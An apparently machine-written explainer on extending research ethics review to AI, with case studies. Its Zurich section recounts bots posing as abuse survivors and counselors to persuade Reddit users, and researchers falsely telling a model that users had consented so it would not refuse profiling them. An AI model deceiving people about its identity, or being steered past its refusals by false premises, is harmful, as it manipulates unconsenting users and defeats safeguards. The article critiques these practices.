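# Adapting research ethics review to AI deployment and frontier model research

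## What does ethics review do, and why is it proposed for AI?

In ethics review, a committee examines planned research before it begins and can refuse to let it go ahead. Hospitals and universities rely on this review to protect the people they study. A researcher who wants to try a drug on patients or interview prisoners first submits a plan to the committee and waits for its decision. In the United States the committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and in Britain it is usually called a research ethics committee. "Ethics committee" is the general term.

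Most work on artificial intelligence never comes before such a committee. Companies train models on text that millions of people wrote, test new versions on their users and release products to whole populations, mostly without outside permission. Much AI research falls outside the oversight of human-subjects research, according to PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, a blog post by the US professional body for research-ethics staff. Researchers, funders, companies and governments have therefore proposed, and in places set up, prospective review for AI, meaning review of a written plan before the work begins. These schemes range from close copies of the committee to ones that share little more with it than the idea of advance review.

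### How an ethics committee works

A psychologist at a US university might have a federal grant to study whether talking to a chatbot makes lonely students less lonely. She would write a protocol stating whom she will recruit, how long they will talk to the chatbot, what she will do if a student mentions suicide, and who can read the logs. She would then send it to the university's institutional review board (IRB). *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs the procedure from there. Its core is the Common Rule, a policy that many federal departments share.

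The IRB must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one from outside the university. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. Before approving the study, the members must find that it exposes students to no unnecessary risk, and that the remaining risk is reasonable given any benefit to the students and the importance of the knowledge the study should yield. They also check that the psychologist chooses her subjects fairly and protects their privacy.

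The psychologist must also get each student's consent. This requires explaining, in language the student understands, what the study is for, what will happen and what could go wrong, and making clear that the student can leave at any time without penalty. An IRB can waive consent under stated conditions, which matters for research on large datasets, where asking everyone is often impracticable.

The members decide by a majority vote of those present. They can approve the study, require changes or refuse it, and if they refuse they must give written reasons and let the psychologist respond. University officials may still block a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. This makes the review binding, whereas an advisory body can only recommend. After approval, the psychologist still needs the IRB's agreement before she changes the protocol, except to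 remove an immediate hazard to a student. The IRB normally reviews studies that went to the full committee again at least once a year, and it can suspend or end a study that has led to unexpected serious harm.

Few of these steps apply to every study. A single experienced reviewer may approve a study of a listed type if its risk is no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination, but only the full committee may refuse it. Some categories of study are exempt. Oversight after approval can be lighter elsewhere. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a study of ethics committees by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes university committees that sort applications by checklist, assess the risky ones once, and make no further checks after approval.

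### Why training a model usually escapes review

The trigger for ethics review is the feature of an activity that makes review compulsory. In the US the trigger has several parts, and AI work tends to fall outside each of them. The first part is a federal connection. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company that builds a language model with its own money.

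The other parts are definitions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, research is "a systematic investigation", a phrase that takes in development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Generalizable knowledge means findings meant to hold beyond the place studied. A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator", professional or student, does one of two things in the course of research:

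- obtains information or biospecimens (blood, for instance) "through intervention or interaction with the individual", and uses, studies or analyzes them; or
- "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens".

Information is private if it concerns behavior in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows or can readily work out who it is about.

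Suppose a woman writes about her divorce on a public blog, under her own name, and a developer copies the blog along with billions of other pages to train a language model. The developer has not spoken to her or changed anything in her surroundings, so she is not a human subject by the first route. Her post is identifiable, but it is hard to call private because anyone could read it, so she is not a human subject by the second route either, even if the model later repeats what she wrote. If an IRB disagreed, the study would probably still be exempt, because the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available.

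Whether the training is "research" is more open to dispute. The developer can argue that it is making a product and has no interest in general knowledge. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP, the committee that then advised the US health secretary on these rules, accepted a version of that argument only for an algorithm that will never be used beyond its original dataset. It held that a tool meant for other people or for data not yet collected resembles a new diagnostic test and deserves the same degree of oversight. On that reading, training a public chatbot would count as research. This would not help the woman with the blog, because the rule protects human subjects and she still would not be one.

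SACHRP argued that the existing exemptions were written before large-scale data collection and AI were common, so a researcher can now comply with the rule and still leave people poorly protected. Someone who combines several anonymous datasets may be able to identify people in them, and a model may infer a sensitive fact that a person never disclosed. The word "generates" was added to the definition of a human subject in 2018 to address something like this, and it gives committees a possible basis for reviewing research that produces private information about identifiable people. It gives them less basis for reviewing research on what SACHRP called "virtual subjects", detailed reconstructions of people whose identity never becomes explicit.

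This was the committee's expert opinion, not the policy of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to the disclaimer in HHS's *SACHRP Recommendations*. The department terminated the committee on March 31, 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. The rule itself has not changed. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, treats the 2018 version as current and observes that advances in AI have helped to reopen questions about its protections.

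### The harms a committee may not weigh

The loneliness study does have human subjects, so the IRB will ask whether the chatbot might distress the students, but not whether millions of people might stop calling their friends if the study succeeds and a company sells them the chatbot. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an IRB that is weighing a study's risks should leave out the "possible long-range effects" of putting its findings to use. The regulation's example is the effect of research on public policy.

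This limit does little damage in a drug trial, since the people at most immediate risk are those taking the drug. AI research is often different, because building a system may harm nobody while using it may harm people who had no part in building it. SACHRP expected most IRBs to read the clause as barring them from protecting groups against profiling or the entrenchment of existing bias. It also pointed out that the rule is lopsided, because IRBs count the value of new knowledge to everyone in a study's favor but do not count harm to everyone from the same knowledge against it. Consent forms are similarly lopsided, because they must describe benefits "to the subject or to others" but foreseeable risks only to the subject.

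There is still a case for the exclusion. A committee that could refuse a study because of how others might use its findings could refuse almost any politically awkward study, and its members would be guessing about events years away and outside the researcher's control. People who want AI research reviewed for its effects on society have to explain how reviewers would do better than guess, or give reviewers a weaker power than refusal.

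### What the Ada Lovelace Institute found

The Ada Lovelace Institute has produced the fullest account of how ethics committees cope with AI. Its researchers reviewed the literature, held workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions in May 2021, and interviewed eight experts. They separated harms done in the course of research from failures of research integrity, such as made-up data, and from the broader effects of research on society. They found that university committees deal almost entirely with harms done in the course of research, and that peer reviewers handle much of research integrity. Often nobody reviewed the effects on society. For example, some image-recognition systems passed institutional ethics review even though their makers claimed to identify gay people or criminals from pictures.

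Committees struggle with AI research partly because their principles come from medicine, where a researcher meets the patient and can ask for consent. An AI researcher may download a set of 70,000 faces from a photo-sharing site and never learn whose they are. Workshop participants worried that committees responded by concentrating on consent and data protection, which they know how to check, and gave too little attention to wider ethical questions. Many members also lacked training in AI methods or in the fields where people would apply them, and most served unpaid. A committee that assesses a plan only once, at the start, cannot see the problems that appear when researchers share a dataset or someone builds a product on a published model.

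The corporate committees looked better in some of these respects. They tended to have more money and full-time staff, and some considered effects on society as well as on research subjects. One said it returned to projects during data collection and after publication. But none of the corporate committees that the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to had a lay member or an outside expert, so employees alone decided which risks deserved attention. Companies often made outsiders sign non-disclosure agreements before consulting them. Some committees could halt a project while others could only advise, and outsiders could see little of this.

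The institute recommended that committees ask researchers for a statement of possible social effects, review high-risk work at more than one stage and involve people whom the research may affect. It also wanted companies to be more open about their decisions and funders to pay for reviewers' time. The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with the US exclusion of long-range effects, because a US university that adopted it for covered research would have to keep the statements out of its IRB's risk judgment. In Britain, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder, took up the recommendations in its Responsible AI programme, according to UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*.

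The findings call for some caution because the participants were already involved in research ethics or AI, the companies described their own procedures, and the institute could not tell how common the better practices were. The workshops also took place a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. Kherroubi Garcia (2023), who co-wrote the report, added a case from after that release in a short summary also titled *Looking before we leap*. A nonprofit had its mental-health supporters use ChatGPT to help write their replies to people seeking support, and its founder claimed that the experiment was exempt from informed consent. Kherroubi Garcia thought ethics committees were best equipped to handle exactly this kind of question.

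### The main proposals

That case resembles ordinary research on people, but newer proposals also cover the work of the leading AI companies. Describing that work requires four terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A training run is the long computation in which a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, which developers sometimes run with the model's safeguards switched off. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Training runs, capability evaluations and internal deployment can all take place without involving anyone who legally counts as a human subject.

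The main kinds of proposed and existing schemes differ in who does the reviewing and how much reviewers can do about what they find.

| Kind of review | Who reviews | What triggers it | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of product experiments | A board independent of the company | An experiment on users, such as an A/B test (showing people different versions at random) | Before the experiment | Advisory or binding, depending on the proposal |
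| Conference review | Ethics reviewers whom the organizers appoint | A submitted paper that raises concern | After the work, before publication | Can affect acceptance, but cannot stop the work |
| Funders' appraisal | A panel for the funder or university | A grant application | Before the money arrives | Can hold up or refuse funding |
| Compulsory state scheme, as in China | A committee working under government rules | AI work that the rules class as ethically risky | Before the work, with later checks | Binding |
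| Company review | Mostly employees | Company policy on research or launches | Before research or launch, sometimes again later | From advice to a veto |
| National board for dangerous research | Experts whom a government appoints | Work that could give someone a dangerous capability | Before the work | Binding in the stronger proposals |

It helps to compare them by which problems each would catch, whom it would bind, when it applies, and what burdens it imposes.

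A review scheme can miss harm to people its reviewers don't consider. For example, an evaluation that asks a model for help with a pathogen has no human subjects, but the danger is to bystanders, who are neither subjects nor users. Reviewers who consider a broader range of harms can still misjudge a plan, a concern highlighted by a covert test of AI-written comments on Reddit users.

Who must undergo ethics review depends on what the reviewers control. A conference can require it of people who want to publish there, but not of a company that keeps its results to itself. A funder can require it of its grantees. Review also depends on how an organization defines its work. If it calls a rollout quality improvement, meaning work to make a service better where it is delivered, the rollout may never go before a research committee.

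The timing of review involves a trade-off. Before a training run, the developer can still easily change the plan but knows least about what the model will be able to do. By publication or launch, the developer has far more evidence, but the model already exists. Possible responses include reviewing in stages and requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

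The drawbacks of IRB review are considerable, and they are the best-documented part of its record. In *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) describe understaffed offices, long delays and committees that send one protocol to the full board while exempting a very similar one. They are arguing for AI tools to help with the work, so they have a reason to emphasize its faults, but the Ada Lovelace Institute reported much the same from older studies, including cases of researchers abandoning projects because of the delay. Some of that delay provides protection, though Porsdam Mann and colleagues doubt that all of it does. A scheme that copied the IRB's procedures for AI could reproduce the delays along with the safeguards.

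## What did ethics review do when AI was tested covertly on online communities?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on Reddit, a website of user-run forums called subreddits. The people did not know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in a study. A university ethics committee had identified the plan's main problems months earlier, but the researchers went ahead without fixing them.

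The forum was r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. The deltas are a public record of people saying they have changed their minds, which made the forum attractive for research on persuasion. Volunteer moderators run the forum, and their rules forbid undisclosed AI content.

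### From the committee to the experiment

A researcher at the university took the project to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Of the project's four studies, only the Reddit study used AI bots. According to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that the committee's recommendations are "not legally binding".

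The lead researcher left the university that September and, by the university's account, began the study only after leaving. The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic.** The language models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalization.** The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
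- **Community aligned.** A model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply, so that it would match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

For each post, the models generated 16 possible replies and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a delay of between ten minutes and three hours. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model, which 404 Media reproduced, included the false claim that the users had given "informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably so that the model would not refuse the task.

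The draft covers comments on 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers discarded those that had since disappeared. On the remaining posts, 18% of personalized comments, 17% of generic comments and 9% of community-aligned comments earned a delta. Among human comments, 3% did.

### How the experiment came to light

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, as "part of a disclosure step" in a study that they said the university's review board had approved. They apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. In *META*, a post to the forum's members, the CMV Mod Team (2025) reported that the moderators had complained to the university and asked it to apologize, examine how the study got through review and advise against publication. They also wanted it to require researchers to get moderators'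 permission before any future experiment on users.

The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would be stricter in future but had no legal power to prevent publication. The university also told the moderators that, in its opinion, the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

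The moderators went public on April 26. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers then apologized more fully and decided not to publish. The university promised a detailed investigation. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users, though she had not opened a formal inquiry. Neither the university nor the commissioner appears to have published an outcome.

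### What the bots wrote

Reports of the experiment's size differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, whereas the archive that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission contains 1,532 comments. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts before the moderators published their list, so the archive is probably missing comments that users once saw. The researchers' count is lower partly because they wrote the draft while the experiment was still running. The choice of total affects the headline success rate. Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives just under 8%, which is lower than the draft's rate for any of its three conditions, but the draft's rates exclude comments on deleted posts.

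In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label each comment in the archive for claims about identity, rhetorical moves and common errors in reasoning.

| What the comment did | Share of 1,532 comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the poster, or corrected or reframed the poster's premises | 93.3% |
| Appealed to an outside source, such as a law or research report | 74.8% |
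| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to an identity, such as the poster's religion or politics | 46.1% |
| Used a vivid case as evidence of how common something is | 43.8% |
| Claimed an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Judged likelihood by fit with a stereotype or a neat story | 40.5% |
| Suppressed or dismissed contrary evidence | 24.4% |

Two people checked the reasoning-error labels on 400 examples and agreed with about 95% of them. That figure is probably too high, since Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same examples to improve the instructions. The archive also doesn't record which condition produced which comment. Human commenters appealed to authority much less often, but that comparison relies on earlier studies of other threads.

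The figure for first-person identity is the most damaging to the researchers, because a language model has no race, job or past. If the labels are roughly right, about two in five comments contained a false claim about who was speaking. The bots posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said that one of them had read each of these comments and judged it harmless.

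### Why the review failed to protect users

The university's ethics committee advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, which the experiment depended on, so this advice would have stopped the study if it had been binding. Because it wasn't, the researchers could ignore it and run the experiment unchanged. They could still write in their draft that the committee had approved the study, which gave it some respectability.

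Swiss law helps explain why the committee was so weak. The Human Research Act requires cantonal ethics committees to review research on disease or on the workings of the human body. Research that collects only data on behavior usually does not need this review, according to the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the faculty committee's guide for applicants. An experiment on a forum of millions can therefore go to a faculty committee that only gives advice, even though a small study that takes saliva samples needs a cantonal committee.

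The researchers also changed the plan after the review. According to the CMV Mod Team, they switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorized to personalized ones without consulting it again. They had relied on a provision for group applications, which cover several studies before all the details are settled. The September 2025 guide, issued five months after the university promised stricter review, still includes this provision, which the moderators had complained about. A group application can run for up to four years, and a change requires a new application only if the researchers themselves judge that it turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes". The guide requires researchers to debrief people immediately after deceiving them, but it doesn't tell applicants to consult online communities.

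The lead researcher's departure then made it unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that none of its researchers or students had been working on the project when it took place, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. But it had also handled the moderators' complaint, announced a warning to the principal investigator and defended the value of the results. The principal investigator and the departed lead researcher may have been different people, but outsiders can't tell because the university withheld their names. The data protection commissioner also did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The committee accepts an application if at least one applicant belongs to the faculty, and its guide has no rule for when that person leaves before the study begins. One remedy would be for the clearance to lapse until another institution takes on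 the study.

Nobody consulted the forum, either. The moderators wrote that they would have refused, and the researchers had little reason to expect otherwise. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, the bioethicist Samia Hurst compared the forum to a school, where a researcher asks the administration before approaching the pupils. She would have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing that let users withdraw their data. She was less sure that she would have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Even a well-designed committee might have missed this, the worst part of the experiment, if the plan had described only an AI making arguments.

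Consulting the moderators would also have brought up the loss of trust among forum members, a harm that consent forms rarely mention. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reported that Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If they don't, the forum loses much of its purpose, even for members who never met one of the bots.

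Most research on Reddit involves no contact with users, and little of it seems to go through ethics review. A 2021 study cited in Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* found that only 13.9% of the studies it examined mentioned an ethics committee or a similar term.

### How good was the researchers' defense?

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that earlier experiments had mostly taken place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being observed. This argument has some merit, because someone who wants to swing an election with bots will not warn the voters, and experiments on people who have consented may give a poor idea of what those bots could do.

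This is a reason to do some realistic research on persuasion, but it is only a weak defense of the researchers' own study. The profiling was the most intrusive part of the study, and it made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate was 13% to 25% with personal information and 12% to 23% without it. The comparison with human commenters has problems too. The researchers dropped more than half of the posts, and *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticized them for not controlling for other bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious". These weaknesses matter ethically because the knowledge was supposed to justify the deception.

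The researchers also pointed out that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views. But they come to hear them from other people, and the rules led them to expect this. On harm, the researchers wrote that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", in a Reddit comment quoted in a press article that the AI Incident Database has archived. This addresses what the comments argued but overlooks who they claimed to be from. A survivor of abuse might confide in another survivor who never existed, even if the advice they got was sensible.

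Nobody seems to have measured how much harm the experiment did. The university judged the risks to be minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, judged otherwise, writing on Bluesky that it was one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The researchers' disclosure did not help settle the question, because they informed the moderators but did not ask the users they had argued with how they felt about the experiment.

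### Koko and GPT-4chan

Two earlier tests had even less review. One was the mental-health trial that Kherroubi Garcia thought an ethics committee should have examined. Koko, the nonprofit behind it, let its volunteers use OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to draft replies, which they could edit or send. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support this way. He reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than purely human ones, but that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them.

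Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that users had known about the feature. He may have been right to call the trial exempt from informed consent, but he was judging his own project. The trial was less deceptive than the Reddit experiment because the model's text reached recipients through a human volunteer. But the recipients were more vulnerable than people looking for a debate, which is the kind of thing a review committee would have asked about.

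The other test took place in 2022 on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model on several years of posts from the site's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He called the model GPT-4chan and used bots to publish thousands of its posts on the same board without telling users that a model had written them. Kilcher described this as a prank. He was not working under a university ethics committee, so the project did not require review, and critics objected that no ethics board would have allowed it. The most effective response came from Hugging Face, the company hosting the model for download, which disabled access to it after the bots had finished posting.

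A stronger committee in Zurich would not have affected either project. Websites and model hosts can take action against people whom no committee supervises, but they usually find out afterward, as Reddit did.

### A persuasion study with consent

While the Reddit experiment was under way, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) were also studying AI persuasion, but with participants' informed consent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant discussed a political issue with an AI model for two to ten turns and rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after. The research had approval from an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT's committee on human subjects.

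This study gave a much clearer answer to the question about personal information. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average across the methods the team tried, and never by more than one point. Telling the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence worked better, raising the persuasive effect by 27% over a basic instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A delta on Reddit shows only what someone was willing to say at the time, whereas this team could contact people again a month later, when 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained.

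The study carried risks even with consent. The models made many false claims, and in one condition the team instructed a model to use fabricated information. But here three committees could weigh these risks in advance, and the participants knew they were in a study and could leave. Consent also made the study somewhat less realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear whether people would keep up long political conversations with an AI outside a survey, so their estimates may be too high for ordinary life.

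Another way to avoid experimenting on people without their knowledge is to use existing posts. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the subreddit's posts to test how persuasive its models were. This method shows how a model's arguments compare with human ones, but not how a real poster would have answered them.

### Asking the community

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and they keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) pointed to other examples, including community-led experiments and the policy for researchers on r/AskHistorians, a history subreddit. The coalition also wanted companies to be more transparent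 about their experiments, and suspected that they were running many similar ones with less oversight. Jaidka and Ahmed suggested that guidelines include community consultation, disclosure of AI authorship and a ban on impersonating people in forums meant for debate.

It is less obvious how much power the community should have. Moderators are volunteers whom members usually did not elect, and they might reject a study because it would make them look bad. Moderators of a forum that organizes harassment would presumably refuse any study of it, so a veto over research that only reads public posts would protect some people who do not deserve it. The case for a veto is much stronger when researchers want to post under false identities where the rules forbid it, because members have relied on those rules and only the moderators are in a position to speak for them. For less intrusive research, a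 committee could hear the moderators' objections and explain its decision if it overruled them.

In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) looked to medicine for stricter standards. In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. A social challenge study similarly exposes people to something harmful that researchers want to understand, such as conspiracy theories or bots. The paper's other main example is a study in which University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether they would notice.

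The Reddit researchers would have had trouble meeting several of the medical standards. Doctors must show that no safer method would answer the question, so the researchers would have had to explain why they also needed personal profiles. Doctors use the lowest dose that works, which for a bot might mean fewer comments and no invented trauma. Doctors also have to consider whether third parties could be infected. On a forum, the third parties who could be affected include everyone who reads the thread and members of the groups the bots impersonated.

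The analogy is weakest on consent, because knowing about the virus doesn't stop a volunteer from catching it, but knowing about a bot may change how someone argues. Sen and colleagues allow for research without consent and list the conditions under which a US committee can waive it. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver and, where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterward. The Reddit researchers could argue that their study was impracticable without a waiver. They would have had more trouble showing minimal risk, since Hurst thought that the trauma therapist persona alone would probably have ruled out that finding.

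Asking for consent can make an experiment less realistic, but researchers can limit this by not describing the experiment in full. Some researchers who study false news tell participants that the study is about news in general and reveal the rest at the end. Similarly, a forum could announce that AI accounts might appear in the next year, without saying when or under which names, and let members opt out. Members would be a little more suspicious than usual, and the most suspicious would leave the sample. If the moderators refused even this, the researchers would have to work somewhere else and accept a less realistic result.

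## When does an AI rollout count as research?

Everyone agreed that the Reddit experiment was research, but a hospital that gives its doctors an AI assistant can say that it is only trying to treat patients better. Hospitals call such work quality improvement and have argued for decades over where it ends and research begins, because the label often determines whether an ethics committee reviews a project before it starts.

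### How hospitals draw the line

US rules define research by its aim of producing generalizable knowledge, so hospitals start by asking what a project is for. In an HHS example, a group of hospitals adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, then checks patients' charts to see whether errors fell. This is not research, because the hospitals are applying a known remedy and checking that it works for them. If a clinic introduces an untested treatment partly to gather scientific evidence about how well it works, the project may be both quality improvement and research.

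Aims are hard to judge from outside, and they come in degrees. A surgeon may want to know her own complication rate, while a hospital chain may want a rule for all its clinics. Some doctors pursue treatment and research at once, as in children's cancer wards, which have long treated many of their patients under research protocols.

Committees therefore look for more visible signs of research. UTC's *IRB Quality Improvement*, guidance from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, lists random assignment as one. People who assign treatments at random usually want a fair comparison, but a clinic that can afford an AI tool for only half its doctors might draw lots because that is the fairest way to share it. Plenty of research also doesn't use random assignment.

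Another sign of research, a departure from usual care, is unreliable. A trial that compares two standard drugs is research, even though every patient gets a treatment that some doctor would have chosen anyway. A doctor who tries something unusual on one desperate patient, with no plan to study the result, departs from usual care but isn't doing research.

A plan to publish is probably the weakest sign that a rollout is research. HHS calls it insufficient, since people also publish accounts of non-research work, and some research is never published. It still matters in practice because many journals refuse original data from projects without IRB approval, according to *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*. A team may therefore seek review to satisfy a journal, whatever the risk to patients.

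### The Michigan checklist

The best-known dispute over these tests concerned a program to prevent catheter infections. Doctors in intensive care often insert a catheter, or tube, into a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can kill the patient. From 2004, more than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan adopted the program, which was designed at Johns Hopkins University and included a checklist of familiar precautions such as washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. The average infection rate fell by 66%, O'Reilly (2008) reported in a newspaper for doctors.

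Peter Pronovost, the Johns Hopkins doctor who led the project, had taken it to the university's IRB in 2003. The IRB exempted it, reasoning that the researchers would only study existing records without identifying anyone. After the results appeared, someone complained anonymously to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the rules on human subjects.

In July 2007, OHRP (2007) found that the project was research on human subjects and that the exemption was a mistake. The records did not count as existing ones, because the hospitals created them after the IRB received the application. The grant application stated hypotheses about infections and deaths, and the published paper repeatedly called the checklist program a "study intervention". Johns Hopkins replied that the hospitals had been doing quality improvement, and OHRP answered that quality improvement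 can also be research. OHRP counted both patients and staff as subjects, and found that the university should have ensured that they consented or that consent was properly waived.

According to a November letter from OHRP (2007), Johns Hopkins told Pronovost to suspend the project and began auditing its other quality-improvement work. Doctors were furious, and many people believed the government had banned a checklist. According to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*, OHRP said it had never stopped hospitals from using the checklist for quality improvement. Only the study's data collection stopped. A hospital that used the checklist without measuring its effect would have had no trouble with OHRP.

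The case ended in February 2008. OHRP (2008) concluded that the project was no longer human-subjects research because the checklist had by then been shown to work, hospitals were using it only to treat patients, and Johns Hopkins received only data without names. The office added that the original study would probably have qualified for approval by a single reviewer and for a waiver of consent. Its acting director said in the same announcement that the rules "should not have inhibited this activity".

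Pronovost then asked how the rules would apply when he took the program to other states. The reply, still on the HHS website, contains the clearest test to come out of the dispute. Each hospital should ask whether it is running the program for a research purpose, or whether anyone has "altered or controlled" it "to answer a research question". If not, the program is separate from the research, and only the collection and analysis of data might need review. The program counted as separate at the new hospitals because they were adopting something they already believed in.

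OHRP's position was more consistent than its critics allowed, because uncertainty about whether something works is a reason to scrutinize it more closely, and the Michigan team was uncertain. But doctors washing their hands posed much the same risk to patients in both phases. The study also turned out to be worth doing. *Explaining Matching Michigan* points out that the original design could not show that the program caused the fall in infections. Later controlled studies, including a randomized trial elsewhere, suggested that the effect was probably real.

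Even the lighter review that OHRP described is a burden, because someone must still apply for it. In Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*, Pronovost said that 40% of Michigan's hospitals were rural and that requiring approval at each site raised a problem of social justice. HHS now points out that one IRB can review a project for many institutions, which partly answers this complaint.

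### Does the label track the risk?

Pronovost later joined a group of bioethicists who wanted to stop using the distinction to guide oversight. The group also included the main architect of the framework it was criticizing, according to The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013). Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, argued for hospitals that learn continually from the patients they treat. In such a hospital, clinicians use the same record to guide a patient's care today and to improve the rules for treating the next patient, so it makes little sense to ask which purpose is the real one.

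They mainly complained that the research label is a poor guide to danger. Ordinary care can be risky and badly supported by evidence yet need no committee review, while a harmless comparison of two routines may need a full application. This gives hospitals a reason to redesign projects so that they don't look like research, even if the results become less reliable. Faden said in Relias Media's *Call to revamp ethical framework on human research* that overworked IRBs also spend time on unproblematic projects that should go to dangerous ones.

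In place of the label, the group proposed seven obligations that would apply to any activity meant to improve care:

- respect patients' rights and dignity;
- respect clinicians' judgment;
- give each patient the best care;
- avoid burdening patients with risks unrelated to their care;
- reduce unjust inequalities in health;
- keep learning from care; and
- for patients, contribute to that learning.

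Even with these obligations, Faden and colleagues would require express consent for some activities. But they thought that many decisions, such as how often a hospital repeats a simple blood test, do not affect anything patients care deeply about, so a hospital could study them without asking each patient.

The patients' duty is the most controversial part. It is easier to defend where patients share in the benefits, as in a public health service, than where a company keeps what it learns. Selby and Krumholz (2013), in *Ethical Oversight*, found the goal attractive but warned that integrating research with care is not easy. Bioethics Today's *Rethinking the Belmont Report* objected that a similar proposal would no longer hold some activities now classed as research to the same ethical standards. Its main concern was cases where the investigator, institution or sponsor has a personal stake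 in success.

That worry is serious for AI, where the company that supplies a tool may also pay for its evaluation. Someone also has to judge a project's risk before deciding how much review it needs, and project leaders tend to think well of their own projects. The objection supports having an independent person judge the risk, but it does little to justify relying on the research label, which project leaders can also apply to suit themselves.

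### How the Facebook study avoided university review

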